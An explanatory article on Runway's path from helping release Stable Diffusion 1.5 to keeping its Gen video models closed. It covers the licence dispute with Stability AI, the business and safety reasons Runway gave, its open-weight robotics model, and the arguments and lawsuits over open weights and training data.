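# Runway's shift from releasing Stable Diffusion to keeping its video models closed

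## How Runway helped create and release Stable Diffusion

Runway is a New York company that makes software for generating and editing video. Cristóbal Valenzuela, Anastasis Germanidis and Alejandro Matamala-Ortiz founded it in 2018 after meeting at New York University. In 2022 Runway helped develop the image generator Stable Diffusion, and that October it put version 1.5 online for anyone to download. It has offered its own video models, the Gen series that began in 2023, only as a service.

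Open models were Runway's business from the start. According to Turing Post (2023), the company grew out of Valenzuela's student thesis on machine learning for artists, and its name is a pun on a runway as a platform for models. Its first product, released in 2019, was a directory that let users run open-source models without setting them up. Video editing tools came later and gradually became the main business.

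### Weights, and what they let an outsider do

A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the examples well. Anyone with the weights and a fairly short program to do the arithmetic has the model. Stable Diffusion's weights fit in a 4.2-gigabyte file, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

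In an open-weight release, the developer publishes this file for download, with or without the training data and code. With a closed model, the developer keeps the file on its own computers, and everyone else sends requests through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets other software use the model). *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) makes the same distinction, using "release" for handing weights and code to someone else and "deployment" for running a system that uses them. A developer can do both. Stability AI, the London company that paid for the computing behind Stable Diffusion, gave the weights away and also ran a hosted version called DreamStudio.

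Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own computer, without an account or a record of their requests. They can inspect how its internal parts respond to any input. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples, such as a few dozen pictures of one person or one artist's work, until it produces similar images. And they can remove the filters by deleting the code that runs them.

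Users of a closed model can do none of this unless the developer offers it as a feature. The developer sees each request, can refuse it or close the account behind it, and can change or withdraw the model at any time. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot change or withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

### Latent diffusion

Stable Diffusion is based on a method that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) to reduce the computation that diffusion models require. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program adds a known amount of random noise to a picture, a neural network estimates that noise, and the program uses the error to correct the network's weights. After many rounds at noise levels from faint speckle to pure static, the network can start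 from static alone and remove noise step by step until a new picture emerges.

The trouble was that each step had to process every pixel. Training the strongest diffusion models of the time took between 150 and 1,000 days of work by a single high-end graphics processor, and producing 50,000 sample images took about five days on one chip. Much of that effort went into detail that no viewer would notice. Rombach and colleagues therefore moved the noise removal out of the picture itself and into a compressed version of it, in four steps:

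1. An encoder shrinks the image to a small grid of numbers, the "latent" representation. If it shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, with 64 times fewer positions.
2. The denoising network trains on these grids. Write z for the grid, zₜ for the grid after t steps' worth of noise, ε for the noise and ε̂ for the network's estimate of it. Training then makes the average of ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t)‖² as small as possible, which is the old objective with z in place of the image.
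3. A second network turns the user's text into numbers, and these enter the denoiser's layers through a mechanism called cross-attention. Every round of cleaning then pulls the grid towards the description.
4. A decoder expands the finished grid into a full picture, in a single pass.

To make a picture from text, the model starts with a random grid and uses only the last three parts. The encoder and decoder are trained first, on their own, and can then be reused with many different diffusion models.

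Rombach and colleagues tested how much to compress images by training versions with factors from 1 (no compression) to 32, on the same hardware and for the same number of steps. Training was slow at factors of 1 and 2, and a factor of 32 lost too much of the picture, but factors from 4 to 16 worked well. In a test of filling in missing parts of images, the compressed models ran at least 2.7 times faster than the pixel version and scored better on image quality.

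For home users, the important requirement was graphics card memory. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reported that the model needed under 10 gigabytes on a consumer card to generate a 512 by 512 pixel image in a few seconds. By the public release, it needed 6.9 gigabytes. Ordinary gaming cards at the time had between 6 and 12 gigabytes, according to Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI*.

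Training was still expensive. CSET estimated that it took more than 250 high-end processors about a month and cost roughly $600,000. Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder and chief executive, hinted to Latent Space that the final run cost much less, but also said that the experiments had used some thirteen times as much computing as that run. So whoever published the weights gave away what that money had paid for, and users could run the model for almost nothing.

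In 2021, Rombach and colleagues published trained models along with their paper. They warned in the paper that cheaper image generation would make it easier to produce manipulated pictures, including deepfakes, which disproportionately harm women.

### Who made Stable Diffusion

The 2021 paper has five authors. Patrick Esser was at Runway, and the other four, Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann, Dominik Lorenz and the group's professor Björn Ommer, worked at LMU Munich and Heidelberg University. The next year, Esser and Rombach trained the same design at a much larger scale to create Stable Diffusion. In an interview that Turing Post quotes, Esser later described Stable Diffusion as "really the same model, with slight changes".

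In its launch announcement, Stability AI named Esser and Rombach as the project's leaders. Stability trained the model on its cluster of 4,000 high-end processors. The data came from LAION, a German non-profit that collects links to captioned images from the web. A separate model had selected a subset of LAION's images for how "beautiful" they were, and Stable Diffusion was trained on that subset. The announcement also credited EleutherAI, a collective of open-source researchers, and Stability's own team, whose lead developer, Katherine Crowson, had done earlier work on steering diffusion models.

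Ommer and Mostaque later disagreed about this division of labour. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) reports that Ommer told Forbes in 2023 that Stability had not known of the work when his group created it and "jumped on this wagon only later on". Mostaque replied that Stability had repeatedly and publicly called itself a collaborator on the first release, alongside LMU and Runway. Both accounts can be true, since Ommer was describing the model's invention and Mostaque was describing its release.

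Runway's share of the work also depends on whether one means the original research or the scaled-up model. Esser is listed fourth on the paper, behind two authors who contributed equally, which suggests he played a supporting part in the research. Stability, which had no reason to flatter Runway, named him as one of the two leads on the scaled-up model.

### The August 2022 release and its licence

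The model came out in stages. Just over a thousand researchers received it in the second week of August 2022, according to ETCentric's *Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* report (2022), while more than 10,000 testers were trying a hosted version. The public release of version 1.4 followed on 22 August. A week later, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) wrote that "they released the whole thing," in contrast to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which was then available only as a hosted service.

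The press and public called Stable Diffusion open source, and most still do. "Open-weight" is more exact, because the licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, restricts what people may do with the model. Anyone may use it, sell products built on it and pass it on, but they may not use it to break the law, generate false information or discriminate against people, among other things. They must also apply the same terms to anyone they pass the model to. In the strict sense, software is open source only if the Open Source Initiative has approved its licence, and Latent Space points out that a licence that limits use can't be approved. Stability used "open" even more broadly. In a statement for the company to the US Senate, Ben Brooks applied the word to any model with publicly available parameters.

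Nothing in the file enforces these restrictions. The software came with a filter for unwanted images that was on by default, but Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* mentioned that users could easily adjust its settings.

A month later, Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, raised this complaint among others in a letter to the White House about what she called an "unsafe release". *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), a rebuttal from the Foundation for American Innovation, dates the letter to 22 September. In the letter, which the voter-information group Vote Smart reproduces, Eshoo said that users had already made pictures of violently beaten Asian women and pornography showing real people, and that anyone could get round the filter by editing the open code. She thought it "plausible and probable" that people had made sexual images of minors too,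 though she conceded that the extent of misuse was unknowable when the model ran on private computers. She asked the government to consider export controls. She blamed Stability AI throughout and did not mention Runway.

### The dispute over version 1.5

By October 2022 users were waiting for version 1.5, which some of them said Stability had been promising for weeks. Runway published it instead, on 20 October, on its page at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The edit history in Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* (2022) shows that a Hugging Face staff member created the page's description that day, so the company seems to have thought it was an ordinary release.

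Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. A Hugging Face employee made the request public in *Legal issue(s)*, a thread opened by julien-c on the model's discussion page. He wrote that Hugging Face did not know what agreements, if any, existed between Stability AI and Runway. He said Hugging Face would mark the model as disputed, might disable the page later, and would like both companies to explain their positions publicly.

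Valenzuela wrote that Runway's mission since 2018 had been to "empower anyone to create the impossible", and that sharing the new version served that mission. He described version 1.5 as a continuation of the latent diffusion research "that we created and published", and named Esser and Rombach as the developers of Stable Diffusion. He said that the model was under the OpenRAIL-M licence and that there had been no breach of intellectual property, and he thanked Stability "for the compute donation to retrain the original model."

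That last phrase mattered to the question of who owned the model. If Stability had only donated computing time, it had no more claim to the result than any other donor. If it had commissioned the model, or agreed with Runway on when to publish, the release might have broken a contract. Valenzuela's "we created" gave Runway too much credit for the 2021 research, for the reasons above, but one solid document supported him on ownership. The copyright line of the licence, in Hugging Face's copy of *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), names Rombach, Esser and contributors, but not Stability.

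One user in the thread went further and argued that nobody could steal the model. Version 1.5 came from further training of version 1.2, so it was a "derivative" under the licence, which lets people distribute derivatives. But the licence doesn't require anyone to publish a model, and it wouldn't cancel any private promises between Runway and Stability. It remains unclear whether they had made any.

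Stability's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the thread. Stability gave no reason in the thread. One participant guessed, plausibly, that Stability had misread the licence and wanted to avoid bad press. The model stayed on Runway's page until Runway removed it in 2024.

Stability complained to Hugging Face about ownership and did not mention safety. But users in the thread connected the delay with Eshoo's letter and supposed that Stability had held the version back to make sexual and deceptive images harder to produce. Many of them thanked Runway for releasing it without those changes.

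Stability's next move fits the users' reading. It removed nude images from the training data for version 2.0, in November 2022, and Mostaque cited protecting children as a reason, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*. Washington had written to Stability but not to Runway. If the users were right, Runway was the less cautious of the two companies that autumn, because it published a model that its partner, under political pressure, was not yet willing to release.

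Version 2.0 was also worse at depicting celebrities and imitating living artists. Mostaque said this was a side effect of replacing the component that interprets text, not a deliberate restriction. He added that users who missed these abilities would have to fine-tune the model to restore them.

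## Runway's case for keeping its video models closed

Runway announced its first video model, Gen-1, in February 2023, less than four months after publishing version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion. Gen-1 changes the look of an existing video to match a text description or a picture. Ian Sansavera, Runway's video workflow architect, said that the company had not yet decided whether to make Gen-1 open source and that the software was at "day zero", according to The Decoder's *Gen-1*.

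On 20 March Runway launched Gen-2, which could make three seconds of video from a text description alone. Reuters reported that Runway would not open-source the model as it had Stable Diffusion, "citing safety and business reasons". That phrase is the reporter's summary, not a quotation, and the report, Tong's *Startup behind Stable Diffusion releases AI system for generating videos from text*, gave no further detail. Runway does not appear to have published a fuller explanation since.

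Tong's brief explanation is ambiguous because it covers both the decision not to release Gen-2 widely at first and the decision not to open-source it. Runway may have limited the initial release for safety and kept the weights private for business reasons, or it may have had both reasons for both decisions.

Runway soon widened access to its video models but did not release their weights. Gen-2 began on the chat platform Discord, where Runway admitted people from a waiting list. By early May, Runway had opened Gen-1 to everyone and Gen-2 to a limited group, according to Axios' *Runway brings AI movie-making to the masses* (2023). By 6 June, anyone could use Gen-2 in a browser or an iPhone app, according to The Decoder (2023). Gen-3 followed in 2024, Gen-4 in the spring of 2025 and Gen-4.5 on 1 December 2025, when Runway (2025) offered it on all its paid plans.

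Valenzuela did not see this as secretive. He told Reuters that Runway differed from Meta and Google, which had published papers on text-to-video models the year before, because Runway was letting the general public use its model. Runway was more open than those two companies in that sense, though people could not have a copy of the model.

### What Runway published about Gen-1

Runway did publish Gen-1's method. *Structure and Content-Guided Video Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (Esser, Chiu et al., 2023) describes how the team turned an image generator into a video editor. Its lead author, Patrick Esser, had co-led the work on Stable Diffusion, and Germanidis was listed last of the five authors.

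The method depends on separating a video's structure (the shapes in it and how they move) from its content (colours, styles, lighting). It works roughly like this:

1. An existing program estimates how far each point in each frame is from the camera. These depth maps stand for the structure. During training Runway blurred them by varying amounts, so that users could later choose how closely the new video should follow the old shapes.
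2. CLIP, a network that turns pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers, supplies the content. In training the numbers come from a random frame of the clip itself, which meant that Runway could use videos without captions. Later they come from the user's text or picture.
3. New layers in the denoising network connect each frame with its neighbours. They switch on only for video, so the same network can also learn from still images.

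The third step gives users some control over flicker. Write I for the network's estimate when it treats each frame as a separate picture, V for its estimate when it treats the frames as a video, and V꜀ for the video estimate that also takes the user's description into account. At each step the model uses

I + ωₜ(V − I) + ω(V꜀ − V).

Raising ωₜ makes the frames more consistent with one another, and raising ω makes the result follow the description more closely. With ωₜ at 0.5 the clips had a wavering, hand-drawn look, while at 1.5 they were smooth.

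To test Gen-1, Esser and colleagues wrote 35 editing prompts with the help of GPT-3. For each pair of videos, one from Gen-1 and one from a competing method, five paid annotators chose the video that better fitted the prompt. The majority chose Gen-1 about three-quarters of the time. The test was small and Runway ran it, but few competing methods existed at the time, and one of the main ones needed about ten hours of preparation for a video that Gen-1 could edit in about a minute.

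The paper gives much less detail about the data. Runway trained Gen-1 on "an internal dataset" of 240 million images and a custom set of 6.4 million video clips, and the paper does not name the source of either. Runway also did not offer the trained model for download. An outsider could therefore learn how Gen-1 worked, down to the batch sizes and the number of training steps, but would need several million clips and a great deal of computing power to rebuild it.

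Runway built Gen-1 on an existing model. Esser and colleagues took their initial weights from a pretrained text-to-image latent diffusion model, which was almost certainly a version of Stable Diffusion, since they cited the 2021 paper for it and linked to Runway's own Stable Diffusion repository in a footnote. They trained it for 15,000 steps on images alone, so that it would generate pictures from CLIP image embeddings, and then for another 110,000 steps with video. Gen-1's ability to generate images therefore came from a model that others could download, and Runway's new training mostly had to teach it movement.

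This was legitimate, since Stable Diffusion's licence lets anyone build a product on the model without publishing the result. But Runway did build a closed product on openly released work, so it benefited from openness before choosing not to practise it with video. SiliconANGLE's *Runway debuts AI model that can generate videos from text* (2023) described Gen-2 in turn as an improved version of Gen-1.

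The paper addresses safety only in its last sentence, which states that the model is not intended for harmful purposes, acknowledges the risks and expresses hope that further work will combat abuse. It does not give those risks as a reason for withholding the weights. Esser and his co-authors had published their 2021 models despite a longer warning about deepfakes. Something other than a newly discovered risk of abuse must have changed between 2021 and 2023, unless Runway thought video was much more dangerous than still images. It may have thought so, but it has not made that argument publicly.

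### Publishing findings and keeping a lead

It is less clear what Runway published about Gen-2. ETCentric's *Runway Opens Waitlist for Its Gen 2 Text-to-Video AI System* (2023) mentioned a research paper on it. In Acquired's 2023 podcast interview *Generative AI in Video and the Future of Storytelling*, Valenzuela called both Gen-1 and Gen-2 "papers we published".

Germanidis, Runway's chief technology officer, gave the clearest statement of policy in 2024, shortly after the release of Gen-3. In *Runway's Video Revolution*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, a host asked how Runway balanced its private interests against disclosure "at a paper level". Germanidis said it was important to publish findings so that companies did not get too far ahead of what researchers in general knew. But he said the field was moving fast and was very competitive, so a company also had to keep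 some specific insights to itself "for some period of time". He added that knowledge spreads eventually anyway, because people change jobs.

Germanidis was answering a question about papers and did not mention weights, but his reasoning applies even more strongly to them. A rival who has the weights can benefit from an idea without having to understand it, rebuild it and pay for the training, all of which would be necessary with only a paper.

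Germanidis thought that researchers paid too much attention to network design and too little to data and the tasks a model learns from it, on which less had been published. If he was right, Runway could describe its networks fairly freely and still keep its valuable insights secret. Valenzuela was blunter about training in a 2025 interview with The Verge, *Runway CEO Cris Valenzuela wants Hollywood to embrace AI video*. Nilay Patel asked him several times whether Runway had trained on YouTube videos, as the press had reported of Gen-3. Valenzuela replied that Runway did not disclose how it trained its models because the field was so competitive, and that "we're probably never going to tell how we do it".

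"Probably never" implies a much longer wait than "some period of time", but the two men may have been talking about different things. Germanidis had research findings in mind, while Valenzuela was being asked about copyrighted material. Valenzuela mentioned only a commercial motive for silence, but artists had already sued Runway over its training data, which gave the company a legal motive too.

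Germanidis's argument that insights lose their value as they spread also applies to old models, though he did not make that point. Valenzuela told The Verge that most models from two or three years earlier had become very cheap to train from scratch. If so, Runway could publish Gen-1 or Gen-2 today without giving up much of a lead. A wish to stay ahead can explain why a company keeps its newest model closed, but there must be another reason, such as safety or the lawsuits, for keeping all of them closed for good.

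### The business logic

"Business reasons" could mean many things. Pieced together from what the founders have told interviewers, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Training a leading video model costs a lot of money before the model earns anything.
2. Runway has to earn that money back by charging people to use its models.
3. If Runway published the weights, other companies could offer the same model without having paid for the training.
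4. So Runway should keep the weights.

Runway's founders have made the first two points publicly. Outsiders have to infer the third, though it is hard to see what else "business reasons" would refer to.

Valenzuela told Acquired that a company like Runway resembled a biotechnology firm more than an ordinary software firm because it needed a great deal of capital for research up front, sold products based on the results, and got better at repeating the process. Computing power and people able to do the research were both scarce and expensive. Germanidis likewise expected the barrier to entry to rise quickly.

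Runway's decision to release Stable Diffusion 1.5 but keep Gen-1 closed can be explained without a change in its views on openness. Stability had paid for the computing behind version 1.5, which Runway gave away in 2022. Version 1.4 was already public, so holding back 1.5 could not have given Runway the market to itself. Gen-1, by contrast, was a model that nobody else had, and Runway had presumably paid to develop it.

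Runway's income comes mostly from subscriptions. In March 2024 it had four plans, from free to $76 a month, and separate versions for businesses (Robison, 2024, *As OpenAI targets Hollywood with Sora, Runway’s CEO is waiting*). Runway told Robison that its annual recurring revenue had grown 24-fold in 2023, but it did not disclose the amount, and such growth is easier from a small base. Later in 2024 it opened an API, with the design company Canva among the first customers. Valenzuela told The Verge in 2025 that revenue was well into the millions but Runway was not yet profitable because it was spending its money on research.

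Publishing the weights could have threatened this income, because a bigger company with plenty of customers could have added an open Gen-2 to its software for little more than the cost of running it. Runway knew from experience how easily a company can sell a product based on an open model, since it had added Stable Diffusion to its toolkit in the autumn of 2022. In early 2024, Runway had about 85 employees, while OpenAI had more than 700 and had just shown its own video model, Sora.

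On the other hand, Valenzuela has often played down the importance of the models themselves. He told Acquired that storytellers don't care about models, only about tools they can control, and that building a good product was harder than building a model. If so, a rival with the weights would still lack a good product, and most filmmakers would keep paying Runway for its editor. I think this weakens the case for keeping the models closed but doesn't defeat it, because the rivals Runway had most reason to fear, such as Google and Adobe, were capable of building products themselves.

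### Models for studios

Runway also trains models for single customers. Valenzuela told Acquired that Runway uses a film or media company's large archive to train a version of its video model with a knowledge of that company's material "that no one else has". He compared the result to a camera built for one customer's sets and lighting.

Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick*, made a deal of this kind. Runway would train on Lionsgate's video catalogue, according to a headline listed in The Verge's *Why Runway CEO Cris Valenzuela thinks AI filmmaking is the future*. The television company AMC Networks also signed an agreement with Runway.

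Keeping the weights closed benefits Runway commercially because a studio such as Lionsgate then has to go to Runway for fine-tuning. Esser and colleagues had shown that they could teach Gen-1 a particular character from 15 to 30 images, mixing them half and half with the original training data so that the model did not forget everything else. If the weights were open, Lionsgate could have its own engineers do something similar or hire a cheaper contractor. A studio would want to keep a model trained on its own films private, but that does not require the underlying model to be closed, since anyone can fine-tune Stable Diffusion on their own pictures and keep the result to themselves.

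Keeping the model on its own computers also gives Runway control over how people use it. Valenzuela, in *How does Runway differ from other startups using generative AI for text*, an interview with the research firm Sacra, said that owning everything from the research to the finished product gave the company "full visibility and control" over how it deployed the product and how people used it. What it learned from users then guided the research. He also spoke of the infrastructure needed to deploy models safely, which is about the closest he has come to explaining the "safety" half of the Reuters phrase. This control lets Runway moderate requests, but it helps the business just as much. In the same answer he called the amount of community innovation built on the open latent diffusion model "incredible", so he was aware of what a company gives up by keeping its model closed.

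### Why Runway's funding proves little

Investors have not been put off. Runway raised $50 million in December 2022 at a reported valuation of $500 million, according to SiliconANGLE. In 2023 it raised another $141 million from Google, Nvidia, Salesforce and others, and by March 2024 it was valued at $1.5 billion. Konrad (2026), in *Runway’s Cris Valenzuela*, put the valuation at $5.3 billion in May 2026, more than ten times the late-2022 figure.

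Runway raised its December 2022 round two months after publishing Stable Diffusion 1.5 and before announcing any Gen model, so it is hard to credit the closed models for its fundraising. Investors in that round were backing a company best known for helping to make an open model. Its reputation from Stable Diffusion may well have helped with the later rounds too.

Runway's fundraising doesn't prove that keeping its models closed helped, because there is no open version of the company to compare it with. Investors were putting a lot of money into AI companies of every kind in these years, and Runway's models also got much better. Two of its investors, Google and Nvidia, had their own reasons to want it to grow, since Runway runs on Google's cloud and video models use a lot of Nvidia's chips. Closed weights also don't guarantee success. OpenAI kept Sora's weights closed and had far more money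 than Runway, but has since shut down the Sora app. Still, Runway did manage to raise money while keeping its models closed, which was useful to a company that was losing money.

### Closed video models and an open robotics model

In late 2026 Runway still offers its video models through its own website, apps and API. Its business has three parts, according to Runway's *Building Real-World Intelligence*: a creative suite, which the company says more than 60 million people have used, a platform for developers, and a robotics division. Among its newest research, Runway's *Research Papers* lists GWM Worlds 2 (September 2026), which generates a scene that a user can move through and change while it runs. Runway released it as a research preview. Solaris draws a working computer interface frame by frame instead of running code, according to Runway's *Introducing Solaris* (2026). Runway also published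 a paper on Solaris, so it still shares research.

Runway's subscribers now also get models from other companies. In November 2026 alone, Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* announced image models from Kling, Ideogram and Minimax and a video tool from LTX. This brings Runway partly back to its first product, the 2019 directory of other people's models. It also suggests that customers are paying for the workspace as well as for Runway's own models, much as Valenzuela had said they would. To the extent that they are, Runway would lose less by publishing an older model.

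Runway has also gone back to releasing weights, though not for its Gen series. In September 2026 it announced Praxis-1, a model for controlling robots, in *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026), and on 11 November it published the weights on Hugging Face and GitHub. Praxis-1 has 27 billion parameters and predicts the next video frames together with the movements a robot should make. According to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026), it succeeded in 46.2 per cent of 1,200 attempts on RoboLab-120, a set of robot tasks from Nvidia, against 42.9 per cent for FLUX 3 Action, its closest listed competitor.

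Runway does not object to open weights in principle. It built Praxis-1 on the same large-scale video training as its world models, so releasing the weights gave away some of what that training had produced. But its commercial position was different from the one it has in video, because Runway is new to robotics and robot makers have good reasons to want their own copy of a model. O'Shei (2026), in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*, argued that the weights and the fine-tuning instructions mattered more than the benchmark score. Makers of specialised machines previously had to use a locked cloud API or train a small model themselves. Now they could adapt Praxis-1 to run on a robot's own chips without sending their data to another company.

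Runway seems to be guided mainly by business, since it opened Praxis-1 in robotics, a market it wants to enter, but keeps its models closed in video, where it earns subscriptions. The pattern also fits its safety reason, because a model built to move a robot arm is a less obvious tool for faking a video of a real person. But Runway released Praxis-1 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which, unlike Stable Diffusion's licence, has no list of forbidden uses.

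## The case for open release, and replies to it

Robot makers can now adapt Praxis-1 without asking Runway, and advocates of open release want the same freedom for people who make pictures and films. They argue that outsiders improve the models they can download and can check both the models and their training data, and that artists with their own copy do not depend on one company. Most of these advocates write about AI in general. Critics who name Runway usually object to its training data, and few seem to have asked it to release the weights of its video models.

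### Outsiders improve what they can download

Stable Diffusion's release let programmers adapt new research to it within weeks. In late August 2022, researchers at Google described DreamBooth, a way of fine-tuning an image generator on a handful of photographs of, say, one dog, so that it could put that dog in any scene. Google did not release the image generator it had used, but in September a programmer adapted DreamBooth to Stable Diffusion. Early versions needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, which few people had at home. By early October, other programmers had cut this to about 10 gigabytes.

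Fine-tuning takes more memory than generating pictures because the computer has to keep extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. The usual training procedure stores two running averages per weight. Stable Diffusion's denoising network has about 860 million weights, so at four bytes per number the averages alone take up

860 million × 2 × 4 bytes ≈ 6.9 gigabytes.

Programmers used a version of the procedure that stores each of these numbers in one byte, which saves about 5 gigabytes. They also discarded intermediate results and recalculated them when needed, which made training slower but used less memory. Other researchers had already invented both methods for other models. Anyone with Stable Diffusion's weights could try them on it without having to persuade Runway or Stability that home fine-tuning was worth an engineer's time.

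Valenzuela had praised this kind of work in the Sacra interview, where he also said that Runway had made the model faster and built several production tools on it. Runway was therefore one of the companies that improved the open model and earned money from it.

Much the same thing happened in video in 2026. On 3 August the Chinese company MiniMax published the weights of H3, a model that makes clips of up to 15 seconds with sound. Downloads passed 24 million in a little over three weeks, and outsiders published more than 300 modified versions, according to 江 (2026), *英伟达团队下场！国产视频模型开源，硅谷公司上门谈授权*. The team behind ComfyUI, a popular program for running image and video models, cut H3's memory use so that it would fit on more home graphics cards. Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the database Redis, wrote a program to run H3 on Apple computers. A group at the University of California, San Diego,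 worked with partners to make H3 faster.

Pika, an American start-up that competes with Runway, trained H3 further so that it needed fewer denoising steps, and released the result as Pika H3 Flex. The testing firm Artificial Analysis shows people pairs of clips made from the same prompt, without naming the models, and turns their votes into Elo ratings, as used in chess. In November, its *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* rated H3 at 1159 and Pika's version at 1124. On the usual Elo scale, voters would prefer H3's clip about 55 times in 100. MiniMax charged $4.80 for a minute of video and Pika charged $2.10, so customers could get nearly the same quality for less than half the price.

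Those prices also illustrate the main objection, that the developer pays for the training while other companies collect much of the benefit. MiniMax may lose a customer each time someone chooses Pika's version. Runway itself benefited this way when it started Gen-1 from an open image model whose training Stability had paid for. Runway would also have little use for some of the community's work, such as fitting a model onto a home graphics card, though a method for making its models faster would cut its costs.

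MiniMax has tried to deal with the problem through its licence. Small users in most countries can use H3 for free, even commercially. But a company whose products earn more than $20 million a year needs written permission, and so does anyone in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. A team linked to Nvidia worked under such a licence when it built a tool on H3 for raising video to 2K and 4K resolution. 江 suggests that big companies will pay for legal certainty, technical support and custom versions even when they can download the file, but gives no figure for what MiniMax earns this way.

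Similar terms could partly protect Runway from the rivals it has most reason to fear. Google and Adobe have legal departments and reputations to protect, so they would be unlikely to sell an unlicensed copy of a Runway model openly. A licence would be less effective against small companies in distant countries, and it wouldn't stop a rival's engineers from studying the weights for ideas.

### Outsiders can check a model and its data

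Daniel Jeffries has made one of the fiercest cases for open models. In October 2022, as an executive at Stability AI, he defended the company's delay in releasing Stable Diffusion 1.5, so he has not always favoured immediate release. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, he compares AI models to the ciphers that protect state secrets. The best ciphers are public, because more mathematicians can look for their flaws, while attackers eventually find the weaknesses of secret ones. He adds that open models are leading the way in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its outputs. Researchers can't do most of that work through a website.

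With image and video generators, the public has been at least as curious about the training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures from LAION's public list. Within days of the August release, the writer Andy Baio and Simon Willison put 12 million of the images into a searchable database, where artists could look for their own names. Other researchers later audited the data for illegal material.

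People outside Runway had no such list for its video models. Runway had described Gen-1's data only as an internal dataset, and when it released Gen-3 in June 2024, Germanidis told TechCrunch that it used "curated, internal datasets". A month later a former employee gave a spreadsheet to the news site 404 Media, which reported in *AI Video Generator Runway Trained on Thousands of YouTube Videos Without Permission* that Runway had secretly trained Gen-3 on thousands of videos from popular YouTube creators and brands, and on pirated films.

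The spreadsheet included the channels of Disney, Netflix, Pixar, Sony and *The New Yorker*, according to VentureBeat. Some sheets listed search terms such as "beach" and "rain" with employees' names beside them. According to PC Gamer, the former employee said these employees had to find suitable videos, which Runway then downloaded through proxies to keep Google from blocking it. Another sheet, "Non-YouTube Source", had 14 links, including ones to an unauthorised archive of Studio Ghibli films and several piracy sites, according to Engadget's *AI video startup Runway reportedly trained on ‘thousands’ of YouTube videos*.

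A list of videos that employees collected doesn't prove that Runway trained on all of them. 404 Media therefore typed the names of listed YouTubers into Gen-3 and got videos of people who looked uncannily like them. The same names in Gen-2, which Runway had trained earlier, produced unrelated results such as generic men in suits. This supports the report but doesn't prove it, since Gen-3 was a better model overall and could have learned famous faces from other videos. The test and the former employee's account together make it likely that Runway trained on at least some of the listed channels.

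Runway did not respond to 404 Media, according to Wccftech's *Whoops! $1.5 Billion AI Video Firm Allegedly Uses Scraped YouTube, Pirated Videos*. Google, which owns YouTube and had invested in Runway, referred 404 Media to an earlier statement that training OpenAI's Sora on YouTube videos would break YouTube's rules. The blogger Werdmuller (2024), in *Runway Ripped Off YouTube Creators*, noted that 404 Media had also linked to the spreadsheet. Creators could now search it for their own channels, as artists had been able to search LAION for their work two years earlier.

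The leak was then used against Runway in court. AI Law Wiki's *Ali Spagnola v Runway AI YouTube Scraping 2026* (2026) lists three proposed class actions over YouTube videos, from Ace Cam, David Vance Gardner and Businessing LLC. The complaint in *Gardner v. Runway* (2026), filed in California on 23 February, cites 404 Media on how Runway got the videos. It accuses Runway of bypassing YouTube's technical barriers to downloading. That is a separate offence from copying, so Runway may not be able to defeat the claim just by showing that training is fair use. Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reports that in early November a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss one such case, finding only that the allegations were good enough for it to continue.

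In October 2026, Runway joined the image company Midjourney in a brief supporting OpenAI and Microsoft, which authors and news publishers are suing. Runway and Midjourney argued that the public benefits of training on copyrighted works weigh strongly towards fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026).

Publishing Gen-3's weights, though, would not have revealed the spreadsheet, because a model's weights contain no list of its training data. With the weights, an outsider can add noise to a video and measure how well the model removes it. An unusually small error suggests that the model was trained on that video. But the tester has to guess which videos to try, and the results are unreliable if the model was trained on most of its examples only a few times. Tencent and Alibaba published the weights of their HunyuanVideo and Wan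 models without publishing the training videos. A company could also do the reverse and name its training data while keeping its weights private.

So a list of sources would be much more useful than the weights to anyone who mainly wants to know whether Runway used their work. Runway has a strong legal reason not to provide one. EVOX Productions, a company that licenses photographs of cars, is suing Stability, Runway and others over about 104,000 of its pictures, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). The choice of defendants suggests that the case is about Stable Diffusion. If so, EVOX could probably count its pictures because LAION's list was public, whereas Gardner had to rely on a leak.

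### Users do not depend on one company

Jeffries also argues that nobody should have to trust a company permanently, because the people who earned the trust may leave. His example is Equifax, a credit agency that leaked the records of about half the people in the United States and still handles their data. He was arguing against laws that would ban open models, not about whether one company should keep its own model private. But his point about trust also applies to a film-maker who builds a workflow around one company's service. OpenAI's users lost the Sora app when the company shut it down. By contrast, when Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off its Hugging Face page in 2024, people who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

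Keirsey (2024) focuses more on money in *Why an Open-Source Future Can Make AI Work for Creatives*. Kent Keirsey founded Invoke, which sold software built on open image models, so he had a commercial interest in the question. He compares closed AI services to the iPhone, which people find hard to leave once their messages and accounts are on it. An artist who spends months teaching a hosted model their style can't take the result elsewhere, so the company can raise its prices. With open weights, the artist owns the fine-tuned model as a file and can use it in any compatible program or sell it.

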